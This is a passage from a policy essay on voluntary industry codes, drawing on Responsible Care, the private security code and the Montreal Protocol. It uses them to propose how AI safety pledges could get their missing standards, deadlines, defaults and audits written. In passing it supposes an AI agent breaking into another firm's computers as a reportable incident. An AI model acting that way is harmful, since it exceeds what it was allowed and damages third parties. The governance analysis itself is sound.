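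In 1996, the board set 31 December 1999 as the deadline for full implementation and began reporting lagging companies to one of its own committees. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. The association said it had never expelled anyone, and King and Lenox quote a board member who called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In June 2000, the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance, but to show the ranking only to members.

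Responsible Care certainly kept its signatories. King and Lenox counted 130 participating companies in their sample in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

### Members cleaned up no faster than anyone else

King and Lenox tested the programme with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government register to which factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including the three years before the programme took effect. Members owned about a third of the facilities.

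King and Lenox weighted emissions by chemical instead of simply adding up pounds, because the register includes both chlorine gas and food colouring. They divided the pounds of each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what each facility would normally emit that year, given its size and type of product. A facility's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size.

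The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that stayed out. They were also dirtier than others in their own line of business, and they worked in dirtier lines of business.

King and Lenox used two methods to test whether membership led to improvement, and the results differed somewhat. In a regression that compared members with non-members, controlling for size, visibility and starting emissions, members improved more slowly. A second model compared each company only with itself over time, which removes the influence of any permanent differences between companies. In that model the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate depends entirely on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safest to conclude that the study found no benefit from membership but did not establish that membership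 did harm.

Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, which the association could easily have presented as a success. But when King and Lenox split the period at 1990, they found that companies outside the programme improved faster after that year, while members improved at about the same rate as before. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined, or that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked worse than they were. Separating the programme's effect from the general trend required both the register and a comparison with non-members.

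### A better test, and a better result for accidents

Any such comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, the programme will look useless even if it helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which are factors that push a company towards joining but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Since joining covers all of Dow's plants, a plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible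 Care existed.

A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. That is debatable, since Dow could presumably use in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. But such learning would make members look cleaner than the programme had made them, so it can't explain why they looked dirtier. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered 2,735 plants, found no average reduction in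 pollution per employee, and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the model.

The same two economists also produced the best evidence in the programme's favour. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66 per 100 plants. The more than fourfold gap is a concern, but both estimates favour the programme, and even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

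The programme reduced accidents but not pollution. A likely reason is that explosions are expensive for the company and impossible to hide, so managers already wanted to prevent them and could use advice on how, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. On this reading, the codes worked where they taught companies how to do something they already had their own reasons to do.

The American Chemistry Council says its members' worker safety incident rate is nearly five times better than that of US manufacturing as a whole. That may be true, but the figure is much weaker evidence than the accident study because it compares members with factories of every kind and doesn't account for which companies choose to join.

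### Outside auditors arrive, and little changes

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association responded to the critical research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the association's programme.

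Certification of the new management system by independent auditors became compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. They also cite an estimate that by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of what the original programme had asked for, up from 13% in 1988. If companies had hoped the codes would keep regulation away, it didn't work for long.

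Economists could test whether the compulsory audits worked, because the audits applied only to members and began on a known date. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant difference between the change in accidents at members' facilities after 2005 and the change elsewhere. Neither result proves that the effect was zero, particularly for accidents, which are rare, but together they give little reason to think that auditing fixed the programme.

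The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not that it met any particular level of emissions, because the programme had never set one. As in the earlier illustration of a lenient text, there was little for stronger enforcement to enforce. Outside checks became compulsory only about 17 years after the first signatures.

### The private security code: 708 signatures, 135 members

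Private security companies guard embassies, convoys and oil installations, often in countries where the courts barely function. After guards from the US company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007, governments and clients wanted some assurance about who they were hiring. On 9 November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers in Geneva, through a process the Swiss government had convened.

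The code already included rules on the use of force, the treatment of detainees and the vetting of staff, but it had no way to check whether companies followed them. The signatories promised to help set up an independent body that would certify companies, monitor their work in the field and handle complaints. A steering committee of companies, governments and civil society groups wrote the body's rules, and it opened as the International Code of Conduct Association in September 2013, just under three years after the first signatures.

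By then 708 companies had signed the code. About 135 became founding members of the association, or roughly one for every five signatories.

Signing had cost a company almost nothing, and the company could then mention the code in its next bid. Membership required annual dues, certification, monitoring and a complaints procedure open to outsiders. A small firm guarding shops or offices, whose clients had never asked about the code, had little reason to pay for that. The drop of more than 500 companies therefore shows that most signatures didn't indicate whether a company would accept oversight, as one would expect when signing costs so little. It doesn't show that those companies decided to mistreat people.

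The companies that did join often had customers who cared about membership. The US State Department announced in 2013 that it expected to require membership from bidders for its main overseas protection contract. Since 2015, Swiss law has required companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to adhere to the code. A company that depends on such contracts would lose access to part of the market if it left the association.

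The code's effect on behaviour is much less clear. Nobody keeps a register of abuses by private guards like the American register of emissions, and the places where abuse is most likely are the hardest to inspect. The association also settled its certification procedure only after it opened, so companies that joined early were promising to meet a requirement whose details had not been decided.

### The disinformation code: indicators later, law later still

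The European Union's first code on disinformation, from 2018, let online platforms report on themselves in whatever form they liked. A much stronger version followed on 16 June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. Signatories chose which commitments to accept and had six months to implement them.

Most of this could be checked on paper. The missing part was a set of "structural indicators", which would measure whether disinformation on the platforms was growing or shrinking. Without them, a platform could report how many posts it had removed, but readers could not tell whether those posts were most of the disinformation or a tiny share of it. The signatories were to develop the indicators in a task force led by the European Commission and publish a first set within nine months.

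The first results came in September 2023, after 15 months, from a pilot by a contractor, TrustLab. It searched six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain for posts on chosen topics and measured how many contained false or misleading claims. Twitter, by then renamed X, came out worst. The pilot made it possible to compare platforms, which their own reports had never done. But it could not show whether the code had made any difference, because there was no measurement from before the code.

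Twitter had already left the code in May 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought it, and faced no penalty under the code for leaving. It was still subject to the Digital Services Act, the EU law that from August 2023 required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

In February 2025, the Commission and the national regulators accepted the code as a formal code of conduct under that law, effective 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but a very large platform that signs must now have independent auditors check every year whether it keeps its commitments. Regulators can also use the code as a benchmark for whether the platform has done enough about disinformation. The EU's code for general-purpose AI has a comparable link to a statute.

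The move also gave signatories a reason to promise less. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, although the code had envisaged this. The approaching audits were not the only possible cause, since the political climate in the United States had also turned against fact-checking. Still, a drafter should expect some signatories to remove commitments they don't want audited.

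### Why weak performers join

The dirtier companies' preference for Responsible Care is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly those the organiser least wants. A company with a poor record gains more from a respectable label than one with a good record. It is more likely to face a lawsuit or a protest, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox treat membership as a kind of insurance.

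Suppose a label is worth $5 million to a clean company and $10 million to a dirty one, and following the code would cost the clean company $2 million and the dirty one $12 million. If the association checks compliance and expels companies that fail, the clean company joins and the dirty one stays away. If it never checks, the dirty company joins, ignores the code and gets the larger benefit. Once outsiders realise this, the label loses value for the clean company too.

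A related problem, moral hazard, begins after a company joins. Once membership protects it from criticism, it has less reason to keep improving. Either problem could explain why Responsible Care's members progressed more slowly, and the pollution studies can't fully separate the two.

Some programmes do better. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises a comparison that Lenox and Nash published the same year, covering more than 4,000 US companies and four programmes in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one programme the more polluting companies tended to join (adverse selection), while in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who failed to comply, and the others had none. Lenox and Nash offered expulsion only as a probable explanation.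 With just four programmes in different industries, another difference between them could be responsible.

Open-ended commitments are especially prone to adverse selection, because on the day of signing there is no text to deter weak performers. Any sorting has to happen later, when the standard arrives and staying becomes a burden. On this view, the private security code's loss of most of its signatories was useful, as were SBTi's removals, because customers can learn more from the shorter list than from the long one. Responsible Care's steady membership is more worrying. Scoring pledges by how many signatories remain would rank these cases in the wrong order.

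### Inspectors in the background

A trade association has few ways to punish its members. Antitrust law restricts how far competitors can jointly penalise one another, and a member that dislikes the pressure can resign and stop paying dues. The pressure may have to come from the state, even where the code is voluntary.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked which of those that had committed to regulate themselves went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

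These findings are compatible because inspections and threats give companies different incentives. Frequent inspection makes neglect risky for every company and reassures each one that its rivals are not saving money by cheating. A direct threat gives a company a reason to commit to something quickly, whether or not it intends to do the work. A government that summons companies and demands a pledge may therefore get signatures from the companies that will do the least to honor them. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, which makes a voluntary code a less promising way to reform the worst performers.

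Their facilities were already subject to a law, and inspectors knew what to look for. Where no law covers the subject of the missing standard, regulators can't provide that surveillance until somebody gives them the power to demand information.

### Codes that did change conduct

The accident study and the American nuclear industry both suggest that industry codes can work, despite Responsible Care's pollution record. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice chose to show its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox add that the industry had few companies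 and that regulation had reduced competition between them. The AI developers in the White House accord are also few, but they compete fiercely.

Certification has a better record outside Responsible Care. Companies must pass an outside audit to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified US facilities complied with government regulations better than they would have without certification, after accounting for their earlier compliance and the fact that they had chosen to be certified.

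This complicates any simple account of the chemical industry's failure, because its auditors also checked management systems and the association had modelled its certification on ISO 14001. At least two things could explain the different results. First, Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law, and a good management system may well stop a company from missing a permit condition without leading it to cut legal emissions. Second, facilities that seek an ISO certificate know the text beforehand and want the audit, whereas Responsible Care's members had joined long before and accepted auditors as a condition of staying. If the second explanation matters, adding certification to an old pledge will achieve less than writing it into a new one.

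Companies with the same certificate can also do very different amounts of work to comply. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified companies in China and found that they chose how thoroughly to comply based on what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.

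Customers also influenced which American textile makers joined their association's environmental code. The code was optional even for members, and Nash reports that about a third took part. Those that did tended to supply companies such as The Gap, Eddie Bauer and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. Chemical distributors went further and wrote the sanction into their code, which requires members to "cease doing business with customers whose practices are inconsistent" with it. Antitrust law makes it hard for competitors to punish one another, but a company can usually choose whom it trades with, and losing a large contract affects a supplier sooner than a disapproving letter from its trade association.

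## Drafting a pledge so that the standard gets written

Responsible Care's members accepted compulsory auditors about 17 years after signing, but the auditors had no required level of emissions to check them against. Drafters have the best chance of preventing this before the pledge is announced, while companies still want the publicity and the organiser can still withhold it. After that, any addition needs the consent of companies that have already had the publicity.

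Judges and diplomats have dealt with unfinished promises for much longer than AI developers have. Judges decide when an incomplete contract is binding, and diplomats often sign a general treaty first and negotiate the burdensome obligations later.

### Agreements to agree

English courts are reluctant to enforce promises to settle something later. In *May and Butcher v The King* (1929), a firm had agreed to buy surplus tents from a government disposals board at prices that the two sides would agree "from time to time". When they could not agree, the firm argued that it was entitled to a reasonable price. The House of Lords held that no contract existed, because the parties had left a critical term to their own future agreement. Viscount Dunedin explained that parties may leave a term open if settling it does not depend on their agreeing again, so the agreement would probably have been binding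 if it had named a valuer to set the prices.

Courts are more willing to enforce an incomplete agreement once the parties have acted on it. In *Foley v Classique Coaches* (1934), a coach company had bought petrol for three years at prices "to be agreed", then tried to get out of the agreement by arguing that it was incomplete. The Court of Appeal held the company to it. The petrol agreement was part of a land sale, and its arbitration clause provided a way to settle the price.

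In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic business promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the Walfords produced a letter from their bank. The Walfords produced it, but the owners sold to somebody else. Lord Ackner called a duty to negotiate in good faith "unworkable in practice", because each side may pursue its own interest and a court cannot easily tell a proper reason for walking away from an improper one. In England, a promise to negotiate with nobody else can bind only if it states how long it lasts, which the owners' promise did not.

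American courts are more willing to enforce such a duty. In *Teachers Insurance v Tribune* (1987), the Tribune Company had signed a commitment letter for a $76 million loan, with many details still open. Interest rates fell, and Tribune refused to close the loan without a particular accounting treatment, which the letter had not made a condition. Judge Pierre Leval ruled that the letter settled the main terms and committed both sides to negotiate the rest in good faith, unlike a preliminary agreement that is complete in all but form. Tribune did not have to reach a final agreement, but it could not abandon the talks or insist on terms that contradicted the letter.

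Breaking that duty can be expensive. SIGA Technologies owned a promising smallpox drug but was short of cash when it agreed to negotiate a licence with PharmAthene in line with a two-page term sheet marked "Non Binding Terms". Once the drug's prospects improved, SIGA asked for $100 million upfront instead of $6 million. In *SIGA v PharmAthene* (2013), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a party can recover its expected profits if the two sides would have reached an agreement but for the other's bad faith. A lower court later set the damages at $113 million before interest, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015.

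Taken together, the cases suggest that an unfinished promise is most likely to bind when:

- the text shows that the parties meant to be bound at once, despite the gap;
- the promise is made to somebody who gave something in return and can sue;
- a named third party, a formula or a court can fill the gap without a further agreement;
- the settled terms are detailed enough to show when a later proposal departs from them;
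- any duty to negotiate, or to negotiate with nobody else, has an end date.

The White House accord of September 2026 fails the first item on that list. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding", so a judge would probably never reach the question of whether the gaps were too wide. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness. A drafter who wants a court to be able to enforce a pledge has to put it into a contract with someone, such as a government customer, a lender or the other signatories.

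The cases are still useful for drafting a pledge that no court will enforce. SIGA lost because a two-page term sheet recorded what the parties had in mind, so a judge could compare the $6 million upfront payment in it with the $100 million SIGA later proposed. Annexing an outline of the promised standard to a pledge lets critics make the same kind of comparison.

### Signing at Vienna, filling in at Montreal

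In March 1985, about twenty states and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised "appropriate measures" to protect it but did not commit to cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in aerosols and refrigerators that scientists suspected of destroying it. Negotiators had tried and failed to agree on cuts. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most aerosol uses, which some of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its producers room to grow.

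Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol set numerical limits. Countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. At later meetings they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and developed countries had done so for most uses by 1996. Every UN member state has since ratified the protocol.

The Vienna text was vague, but in a separate resolution the conference told the UN Environment Programme to convene negotiations on a CFC protocol and aim for a signing conference in 1987. The missing standard therefore had a convener and a target year from the start. The two sides also agreed to hold technical workshops in the meantime, where they could argue about the costs and effects of different controls without committing to any.

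Outside events helped the talks a great deal. In May 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986. In the United States, a settlement with an environmental group that had sued required the Environmental Protection Agency to decide on domestic CFC rules in 1987, and members of Congress were proposing trade restrictions against countries that did nothing. Foreign producers could therefore expect American measures even if the talks failed.

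It is hard to say how much the early signature contributed, because the ozone hole and American pressure might have produced a treaty anyway. Governments used the same sequence for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but achieved much less. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew. A few producers made CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas the whole economy depended on fossil fuels. Signing first seems to work when someone is responsible for writing the rest of the agreement and the signatories expect something worse if it isn't written. Several of the Montreal Protocol's clauses are worth copying even where those conditions are weaker.

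### The standard-writer and the deadline

The case for letting a signatory write its own standard is stronger for AI than it was for CFCs, because the company that trained a new model holds much of the evidence about it. Cofone (2026) observes in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which their own AI systems are measured. Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that a path towards a self-regulation standard is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

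A drafter who has to let signatories write their own standard can still specify what it must contain. The pledge can require each threshold to come with a test, a passing score, the name of whoever runs the test and the action that follows a failure. The signatory then chooses each of these but cannot omit any. Similarly, when a US sales contract lets one side set the price, the Uniform Commercial Code requires that side to set it in good faith.

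An outside writer needs a reason to finish the standard and enough staff to do it. If the signatories write it together, majority voting prevents the most reluctant company from delaying the rest, but it also deters companies that refuse to be outvoted. Either way, it helps to have a second writer who takes over if the first fails.

A calendar date makes a firmer deadline than a summit, although a summit attracts attention that may push companies to deliver. A drafter can also tie the deadline to something the signatory wants to do, such as by requiring a company to publish its thresholds before it releases its next major model. This deadline arrives sooner for faster companies, and a company cannot wait it out without giving up the release. The pledge needs to define "major", because otherwise a company could avoid the deadline by calling its next model a minor update.

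Intermediate dates help because they reveal a delay while there is still time to respond. The White House accord got its dates 65 days after the signing. Under the December schedule, a roadmap is due one month before the minimum standards, which is a sensible order but a very short interval. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force had adopted its charter in October, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) gives the period for its work. If the 120 days run from mid-October, they end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. A drafter could have used that date for a published government response to the six texts.

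### What applies if nobody writes it

Many pledges set no default to apply until the standard is written, so a signatory who dislikes the coming standard gains from every month of delay. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), proposed penalty defaults, which are rules that at least one party would dislike, chosen to push the parties into writing their own. In their example, an American court will supply a reasonable price if a contract of sale omits one, but it generally refuses to enforce a contract that omits the quantity, so the parties make sure to include it.

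The default should therefore be worse for the signatory than a reasonable standard, and it must already be written. It also has to be believable, because a default so harsh that everyone expects the organiser to waive it will not get the standard written any sooner.

The Montreal negotiators scheduled a final cut, to half of the 1986 level, that would apply by default unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The cut required no further action from its supporters, and a country that wanted to stop it had to assemble a very large coalition.

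The EU's AI Act shows what can happen when the default exists but officials don't use it. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies could show compliance by following harmonised technical standards. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these by April 2025, but they missed that date and were still drafting in 2026.

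In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available. It also proposed final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 in case that never happened. The Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and kept the final dates. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

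In its proposal, the Commission gave late standards as its first reason. It also cited late guidance and member states' slowness in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act, and argued that keeping the date would raise costs without good cause. There is no reason to doubt that the late standards were a real problem, since a company cannot easily redesign a hiring system around a document it has not seen.

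The missing standards were probably not the only reason for the postponement. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. It then included the postponement in a wider package meant to make European companies more competitive. The package also relaxed duties that did not depend on the standards, such as the requirement that companies train their staff in the use of AI.

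The Act also provided for late standards. Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies don't deliver, and a company that follows them gets the same legal presumption of compliance. The Commission could have prepared these when the April 2025 deadline passed. This would have taken expertise and time, and the Commission was behind on its own work, having missed the February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Still, the optional power did little to hurry anyone. A stronger clause would have required the Commission to start drafting the day the standards bodies missed their deadline.

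The Commission's original plan risked delay, because if duties start only when a standard is ready, people writing the standard who would rather avoid the duties have a reason to work slowly. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. The final dates limited the risk, and any pledge that waits for a standard needs a final date too.

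### An interim minimum

Signatories who expect the standard to measure them against their past conduct may behave worse between signing and delivery, to start from an easier baseline. The Montreal negotiators prevented this by choosing 1986 as the base year. When the countries signed in September 1987, they could no longer change what they had consumed the year before.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A company's pledge could include a comparable clause, committing it not to weaken its existing safety rules before the new ones arrive. A good reason to include this clause is that it would burden only a company that was about to loosen its rules.

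Some duties need no threshold, so they can start immediately. In October, the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company can report that an agent broke into another firm's computers before anyone has defined intolerable risk, and such reports would help whoever writes the standard decide where to set the limits.

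An interim minimum may stay in place too long. If it is comfortable enough, the signatories and the public may lose interest in the real standard. An expiry date helps, provided that a stricter default then takes effect, because otherwise no rule would be in force.

### Public or secret text

In 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary US government review of the most capable AI models, and the government has classified the threshold at which a model qualifies. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers can give national security agencies early access to their models with the greatest cyber capabilities, but the agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch.

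Secrecy has a decent justification here. Foreign governments could learn from a published threshold for hacking ability which attacks American agencies fear and how well those agencies can test for them. A developer could also use the threshold to train a model to score just below it.

But secrecy weakens a voluntary scheme. If a company launches a model without a review, outsiders can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold or the company ignored it. The company's reputation is therefore safe either way, and the government has no legal power to require a review. Officials could also raise the threshold, and only people with clearance would know. A company that does take part can't prove to customers that it did what the scheme expected.

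A drafter can keep the sensitive part secret and publish the rest: who set the threshold and when, how many models crossed it, how many of those were reviewed, and whether the threshold has changed. The agencies could add a public proxy, such as an amount of training computation, above which every developer must state whether it requested a review. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the classified text, a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. When the text is declassified, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that it is the original.

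Companies have a weaker case for keeping their own thresholds secret. The document should leave out details of how to make a weapon, but it can usually state the level of ability that triggers a safeguard, and the safeguard itself, without revealing much to an attacker.

### Revision

A standard for a fast-changing technology will need revisions, and a pledge that forbids them will push signatories to leave. The Seoul text goes to the other extreme by letting each company change its approach as long as it explains why. Anthropic used the same kind of freedom in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

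A reasonable compromise is to let signatories tighten their standards at once, but require them to announce any loosening some months ahead, give their evidence, and let an outsider comment before the change takes effect. The looser standard should also not apply to a model that has already crossed the old threshold. Otherwise a company can wait until a model crosses the threshold and then raise it. The drawback of the notice period is that a company that mistakenly set too strict a threshold has to follow it until the period ends, while its competitors don't.

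The Montreal Protocol separated small revisions from large ones. Parties can adjust the schedule for a chemical already on the list, by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In practice, the parties have made adjustments by consensus, but a country that might lose a vote has more reason to compromise. The protocol also required an expert assessment of the science at least every four years, starting in 1990, so that revisions followed a timetable instead of waiting for a crisis or a lobbying campaign.

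### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that restrains itself alone may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, leaving the world no safer. That is the argument for making a promise conditional on what rivals do. But with conditional promises, every company can wait for the others and honestly report that the condition has not been met.

AI developers have made several statements about slowing down. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. By September, Duball reports, many of the developers at the White House roundtable had joined calls to pace the development of frontier models, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the most vocal. These statements do not define what would trigger a pause, and a single small laboratory could defeat Hassabis's condition by refusing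 to join.

OpenAI made a more specific pledge in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But a rival could not have relied on this pledge, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was value-aligned and what its chances were, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

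A usable conditional pause must specify which companies have to join, what they must stop (large training runs, releases, or the use of AI to do AI research), who confirms that they have stopped, and when the pause ends if nobody renews it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would have to specify the same things before any company could be held to it.

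The Montreal Protocol took effect once at least eleven states, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. No single country could hold it up indefinitely, and early ratifiers knew they would not be acting alone. Once in force, the protocol banned imports of CFCs from countries that had stayed out, so a holdout lost part of its market instead of gaining one. A pause clause could similarly start when developers with, say, 80% of the computing capacity used for frontier training had signed, if someone could measure that share.

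Making only the most burdensome duties conditional also helps. Publishing thresholds, reporting incidents and admitting an auditor give competitors little advantage, so a signatory can start doing these things whatever the others do. They also produce the information that everyone would need to decide whether the condition for a pause had been met.

### Terms of exit

A voluntary pledge cannot stop a company from leaving, but the drafter can decide how much notice the company must give and which obligations it must still meet. Under the Montreal Protocol, a party could not give notice of withdrawal for its first four years, and the withdrawal took effect a year after notice.

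Support for leaving a pledge can fade during the notice period. The first US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election, and the new president rejoined within months. The agreement's one-year notice period may be too long for AI, where a company could release several models in that time, but even 90 days' notice would stop a company from leaving the day it crosses a threshold.

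A company that leaves the pledge should still have to meet the duties that arose before it left. If it released a model under the pledge, it should continue to monitor that model and finish any audit in progress. The pledge should also require a public letter of withdrawal with reasons, so that a departure isn't mistaken for an omission from the list of signatories. Strict terms will discourage some companies from signing, but starting with fewer signatories may do little harm, given how many of the private security companies disappeared once membership involved oversight.

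### What the promised audits could test

In the White House accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, companies promise to adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and to give their oversight staff enough power. The points on outside evaluation set only broad requirements, so an auditor needs a method from elsewhere.

Several audit standards exist, but none of them sets a level of capability or misalignment at which a model fails. ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, governs how an auditor gathers evidence and reports. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify it. Anthropic has had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025,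 so a pledge that promises only "certification" might change little.

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading audits. They range from limited outside testing to checks thorough enough for states to rely on in a treaty. A pledge could specify a level, so that readers would at least know how thorough the audit was.

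ISAE 3000 gives the auditors some leverage to get the missing standard written. Before accepting an engagement, an auditor has to establish that suitable criteria will exist and that readers of the report will have access to them. The companies are to hire their auditors before the minimum internal standards are due, so a careful auditor would insist on seeing a draft, and on publishing the criteria or describing them in its report.

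### Rewriting one clause

The December deadlines that Stan lists left the promise to adopt controls without an outside standard-writer, a default or a judge whom the companies do not choose. The wording below is invented and shows how a drafter might complete the clause. It starts from this version:

*Each company will adopt controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models.*

| Addition | Possible wording | What it costs a signatory |
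|---|---|---|
| Standard-writer | "A committee of one member from each company and three outsiders, whom the National Institute of Standards and Technology appoints, will write minimum standards for these controls by majority vote." | Its veto, and some of its engineers' time |
| Date | "The committee will publish the standards by 31 January 2027." | The option of waiting to see what rivals do |
| Default | "If it does not, each company will keep to its safety framework as it stood on 29 September 2026 and will release no more capable model for 90 days, or until the committee publishes, if that is sooner." | Possibly a delayed launch |
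| Judge | "An auditor from a list that the Institute maintains will decide each year whether the company meets the standards, and will publish the decision." | Control over bad news, and evidence for anyone who sues |

With six companies and three outsiders, the committee needs five of nine votes to pass a text. The outsiders can pass a strict text if two companies agree with them, so a company that already has expensive controls could help impose those controls on its rivals. Five companies can also pass a lenient text over the outsiders' objections. The outsiders therefore matter most when the companies disagree. A drafter who expects the companies to vote together should require at least one outsider's consent.

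The deadline adds little burden on its own, and the companies have already accepted it in the December schedule. The main risk is that the standard will be rushed and weak, so the pledge should also list what the standard must contain.

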